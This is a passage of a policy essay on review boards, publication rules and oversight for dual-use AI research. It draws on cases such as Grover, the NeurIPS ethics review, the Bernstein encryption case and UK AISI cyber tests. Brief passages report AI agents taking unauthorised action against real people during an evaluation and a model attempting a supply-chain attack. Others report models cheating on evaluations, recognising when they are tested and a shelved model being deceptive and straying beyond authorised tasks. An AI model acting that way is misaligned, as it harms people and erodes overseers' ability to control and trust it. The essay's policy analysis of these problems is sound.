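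Zellers argued mainly that defenders need the weights. A strong generator lets them study the attacks they are likely to face, and Grover could also be turned into a detector. It identified its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy, depending on what the adversary was assumed to do. It identified GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on them. Zellers thought that an online interface with only limited access for researchers would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of defensive work.

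Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing its models on the grounds that they were not dangerous. When Salesforce released CTRL, he accepted that such models were dangerous, but argued that researchers therefore needed access to expose malicious uses and guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as an argument borrowed from computer security, one that works only if access leads to a defence that people can put in place.

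Grover's results gave some support to both sides. The detector was accurate, but when the developers used it to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to catch until it had trained on many of them. A public detector would let propagandists do the same filtering. As models improved, the claim that they were too weak to be dangerous would stop being true, but the argument that defenders need access would still apply.

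Zellers's team published the smaller versions of its model but at first gave the largest only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams in all. Zellers disliked having made up the rules for access without consulting anyone, and suggested that peer reviewers might vote on whether to release a model's weights.

### What conferences and journals could do

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, spent two years consulting researchers about such rules. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

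1. Researchers should state in their papers what is new, what it is for, how much computing it took and what its consequences might be.
2. They should discuss those consequences routinely with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a project can still change.
4. They should commend people who point out risks.
5. Conferences and journals should include the discussion of consequences in peer review.
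6. They should set up a separate process to decide what to do about risky papers.

The last two divide a job that a single reviewer might otherwise do. Peer reviewers would judge how well a paper discusses its possible effects, much as they judge its discussion of earlier research, but they would not decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish. A small improvement might need only a sentence and a reference, while a major advance would need a fuller account.

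A group of experts from several fields would decide whether to publish papers that were good enough to accept but appeared to carry a serious risk. They would first look for a safer way to publish, such as removing some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people, and would refuse a paper only as a last resort. Partnership on AI warned against relying only on the risks that authors list, because authors would then learn to hide the worst ones.

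The process has drawbacks even if it works as intended. Peer reviewers are already overstretched, a careful account of possible misuse could serve as instructions, and approval might make people think a paper is safer than it is. Partnership on AI also suggested that the field consider an advisory body like the NSABB and sort research into risk levels. Work that made an activity much easier to do on a large scale, or let a machine impersonate people, would get more scrutiny. Partnership on AI saw the H5N1 dispute as a reason for caution, since the NSABB had reversed its advice on publication.

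The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which held public consultations with Partnership on AI in May 2020, proposed following the biological rules more closely, with an AI category modelled on dual-use research of concern (DURC) and peer reviewers scoring each paper's risk. Scores would make it easier to select papers for further review and to compare decisions. But they would depend on the judgement of technical reviewers, and Partnership on AI thought that assessing consequences required different expertise. The institute recognised that strict rules might constrain innovation or push research into a "black market".

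### The NeurIPS experiment

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a version of this in 2020. It required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Peer reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and specialist reviewers then examined the flagged papers that might otherwise be accepted.

The conference received more than 9,400 submissions that year. The organisers reported that 13 papers went to the ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as explaining the risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that covers societal impact and matters such as reproducibility.

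So a large conference can reject papers on ethical grounds without stopping its work. However, the 2020 figures provide little information about dangerous capabilities, because the reviewers considered every kind of ethical problem, including the use of people's data without consent. The figures also don't show how many risky papers the reviewers failed to flag.

### Computational biology

Publication decisions matter especially in computational biology, because the current US ban on high-risk life-science research exempts work done purely on computers. In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on how to share such research while limiting misuse. Such workshops gather views but do not issue joint recommendations, so this one left journals and researchers without an agreed rule.

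Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests that a single decision to publish or withhold would be too crude. A paper about a model that designs proteins may help other scientists check the method, while the weights would let someone with little computing power run the model. The training data could help a better-equipped group build its own version. A journal could publish the paper and ask the researchers to restrict the weights, but that would achieve little if others could cheaply recreate the model from the data and code.

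### Review often comes too late

As with the H5N1 papers, the work is already done by the time a conference or journal receives a paper. Reviewers can limit who learns how to repeat it, but someone may already have copied or stolen the model, and its developers may be using it.

AI researchers routinely post preprints before peer review, and companies announce models on their own websites. Grover's developers posted their paper in May 2019, seven months before they presented it at NeurIPS. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a blog post, so no conference had a chance to review it first. Rejecting a paper that is already online denies its authors some prestige but does not remove the information. The possible loss of prestige still gives authors who want to publish at a conference a reason to take its rules seriously in advance.

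### Free speech and compulsory review

A government could try to close these gaps by requiring approval before publication, as some proposals for an AI treaty would. In the United States, such a requirement would face First Amendment objections. The best-known precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s. Export rules classed such software as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code.

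Bernstein sued in 1995, in the case usually known as *Bernstein v. United States*. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government moved encryption to a different set of export rules, and the court ruled against those too. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed, two to one. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

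The appeals court withdrew the 1999 ruling in September of that year and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, though people often cite the ruling as if it were still binding. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case returned to the district court. That court dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein in the way he feared.

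The Sixth Circuit also treated code as speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case. The Second Circuit did the same in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does even though code is also speech. A compulsory review of AI papers would therefore stand a better chance in court if it had narrow criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a judge.

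The First Amendment might protect model weights less than papers. The 1999 panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and it declined to say that all software is expressive. Hardly anyone reads a file of billions of numbers for the ideas in it, though a developer could argue that publishing one is part of scientific communication. Conferences, journals and private funders can refuse a paper or attach conditions to a grant, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

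## Could a review board oversee frontier AI development?

The boards described so far mostly deal with researchers who write a plan, apply for money and publish a paper. Frontier AI companies pay for their own work, publish what they choose, and often learn what a model can do only after training it. A board overseeing them would have to decide what to review and when, keep pace with new models, and have some way to make companies comply.

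### Capabilities that appear only in testing

A review board can see the danger in a proposal to make a flu virus spread between ferrets because it is clear from the application. A plan to train a better general-purpose model may list only improvements in the model's programming and its ability to work independently. Yet the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of such general improvements, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

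AISI's latest results show how abruptly that ability can improve. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted weakness. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) compares three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

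| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore more relevant to what a thief could do with stolen weights, and don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

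There was some warning of the improvement. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that its early tests could not rule out the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A board reading the training plan could have predicted that the model would be better at hacking, but it could hardly have known whether the model would fail every time, like GPT-5.6 Sol, or succeed every time.

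A board could deal with this by reviewing a model at several points against a list of dangerous capabilities drawn up in advance. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed much of this for models trained on biological data in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (PLOS Computational Biology, 2025). They based their list on the kinds of experiment that already count as dual-use research in biology. It covers capabilities rather than particular pathogens, because a list of known pathogens would miss new ones. They would start with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic. When they wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of their examples, designing virus variants that evade immunity.

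Under the proposal, developers would disclose before training a model what safeguards they would require if it proved dangerous. They would test the model before deployment, and a result above a preset threshold would trigger action, such as restricting access to approved users or submitting the model to a government assessment of its risks and benefits.

A board for frontier AI would need to review a model before the company's own staff start using it, because a model can cause harm before its release. Pannu and colleagues do not propose such a review. Even testing a model can be dangerous. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Its later investigation examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or services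 they rely on. A board could therefore review the containment before testing starts, as a biosafety committee does for a laboratory.

Good test results would not prove that a model was safe. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and found that models can do more with more computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. In biology, researchers may have to make a dangerous design to find out whether it works, so the US government has asked for harmless substitute tests.

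### Research too small for a computing threshold

Regulators often decide which models need attention by how much computing power was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law applies above 10^26. These thresholds identify large models, but much of the research that improves such models uses far less computing power.

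Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips supply, or around 10^21 operations in total. California's threshold is 100,000 times higher. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but even that was 100 times too high to cover work on this scale. Few consumers own eight H100s, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

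A computing threshold would still catch some of this research later. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a company has to test an idea at greater scale before relying on it. But by then the discoverers may have published it, which would let anyone with enough computing power try it.

Scher suggests registering organisations rather than watching every programmer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would register with an inspection body, then submit their research plans before starting work and their results before publishing. Software could do much of the checking. The number of people able to advance frontier AI is probably in the tens of thousands, which makes registration more practical.

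However, this proposal presupposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher lists plan review and publication review among 28 ways for governments to check whether others are complying. Frontier capabilities research would already be illegal, so reviewers would only have to decide whether a project was banned. Without a halt, they would also have to weigh the benefits of legal research against its risks and decide how much risk to accept. Scher does not define what the agreement should ban, and warns that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

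Even during a halt, registering plans would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for a company to claim ignorance. A determined violator would not register, so Scher would rely more on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Registration would also become less useful as AI takes over the research, because a secret data centre could then make progress with few human experts. And a government could misuse the inspections to suppress legitimate work.

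A board could require AI companies to register once, without halting their research, and to submit only projects in a few listed categories, such as training a model to attack computer networks. This would catch some small but openly dangerous projects. The board would still need to test finished models, because general research outside those categories could turn out to make models better at hacking.

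### Reviewing models quickly enough

The new American body for reviewing high-risk pathogen research aims to finish each case within 90 days. OpenAI has recently released a new model about every 67 days on average. It launched three in the roughly 200 days after AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 around the beginning of May 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and, in mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra. If each review took 90 days and began when a model was ready, the next model could be ready before the board had decided on the previous one.

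Development may also be getting faster. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

A long delay would also use up much of the leading companies' advantage. AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A board that held back a closed model for three months could give defenders useful time to prepare, but it could not expect the model's cyber abilities to stay rare for long.

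Testing a finished model can take much less than 90 days. Constantin reports that AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, about a week before the launch. Building the Zero Energy network had taken much longer. A board would therefore need to prepare its tests and thresholds well in advance. It would also need to keep preparing harder ones, since the Astra models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. The board could also review the plan and the containment during training.

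The level of review would depend on how close a model came to a danger threshold. If it stayed well below every threshold, the company might only have to notify the board. If it came close to one, a few specialists could examine it quickly, and if it crossed one, the full board would consider it before release. IRBs already have a similar short procedure for low-risk studies. Scher thinks automated review of research plans could be much faster than an IRB, though the hardest cases would presumably still need people.

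The level of review should depend on test results rather than on whether the company calls a model a minor update. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, though its name suggests a small step. Someone outside the company would also need to run or check the tests. Otherwise the company would in effect choose its own level of review, and the board might never see the worst cases.

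### Making a company comply

Neither Stanford's grants nor federal research money would give a board any hold over a company that pays for its own research.

An AI company could agree to be bound by a review board's decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) considers how AI companies might set up boards to reduce risks to society. Such a board could act as an IRB for safety and ethics in general, reviewing publications and model releases and perhaps delaying or vetoing them.

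An internal board would find it easier to get information, but management could ignore its decisions or disband it. An external board could be a separate legal body with a contract that made its decisions binding. Even then, it could not physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept a board with that much power.

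Among the company boards described here, only Meta's Oversight Board had binding powers, and those covered decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funded it several years in advance through a trust, which made it harder to punish the board by cutting its budget. Google closed an advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

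#### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. So a company can stop a release without an outside board, even when the delay might help its competitors. But OpenAI wrote the standards and made the decision itself, and it could have decided differently.

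OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability and released it, so the highest danger level under OpenAI's rules does not automatically prevent a release. Much depends on whether the safeguards work, and an outside board would want to test them. In February, AISI had described an automated method for bypassing the protections of even the best-defended AI systems.

Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its safety claims. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of AI models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was more favourable. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's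 mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

For the November work, Anthropic gave METR extensive private information but kept the right to redact it from anything METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

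A reasonable argument for such redactions is that a board concerned about dangerous knowledge should not publish information that could speed up AI development. METR saw the evidence, so its judgement is worth more than that of someone who read only the published version. But other experts cannot fully check its reasoning, and METR had no power to stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model. A board with legal authority could see confidential evidence, publish a shorter explanation and make a binding decision.

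#### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get a board's approval before it trains a frontier model or publishes research about one. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, does not require large developers to get the state's permission to proceed, but they must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state.

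The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate the models and reduce serious risks. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but it does not license training or release in advance. Pannu and colleagues point out that the act excludes models used only for scientific research.

China comes closer to requiring permission. Companies must complete a security assessment and register certain generative AI services before offering them to the public. The assessment largely covers prohibited content, and the rules exempt research and development of services that a company does not offer to the public.

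A legislature could give a board stronger powers. Scher mentions the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors at an AI company could see training plans and internal tests without waiting for the company to submit them. A law that also let them forbid publication would have to overcome the free-speech objections that American courts raised to the encryption rules.

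### Requiring a report instead of permission

Governments could instead require companies to report dangerous capabilities without giving anyone the power to approve or refuse a project. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed such a system, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. Anyone who found such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, who would assess the reports and pass important ones to the government agencies and companies best placed to respond. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mix of both.

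A system for reporting dangerous capabilities would avoid several of the difficulties of a review board. It would cover capabilities that people discover only in testing, and a small laboratory could use it as easily as a large company. Development would not have to wait for a decision. The system would be easier to introduce than a board because companies would keep control of their models. Pannu and colleagues suggested a related measure for biology, a secure system through which developers could share their evaluations with one another and governments. Some companies had kept their evaluations private for fear of spreading dangerous information.

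The response to Zero Energy shows how such a report could help. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the network's design, and after the results came out it told organisations to reassess their defences immediately. But AISI published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. A confidential report before the launch could have allowed the operators of hospitals and power grids to start sooner.

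A warning, like a published paper, helps only if defenders can act on it. A company might also fail to test for a dangerous ability or interpret the reporting rules narrowly. If it reported the danger honestly but released the model anyway, the coordinator could warn others but could not stop the release.
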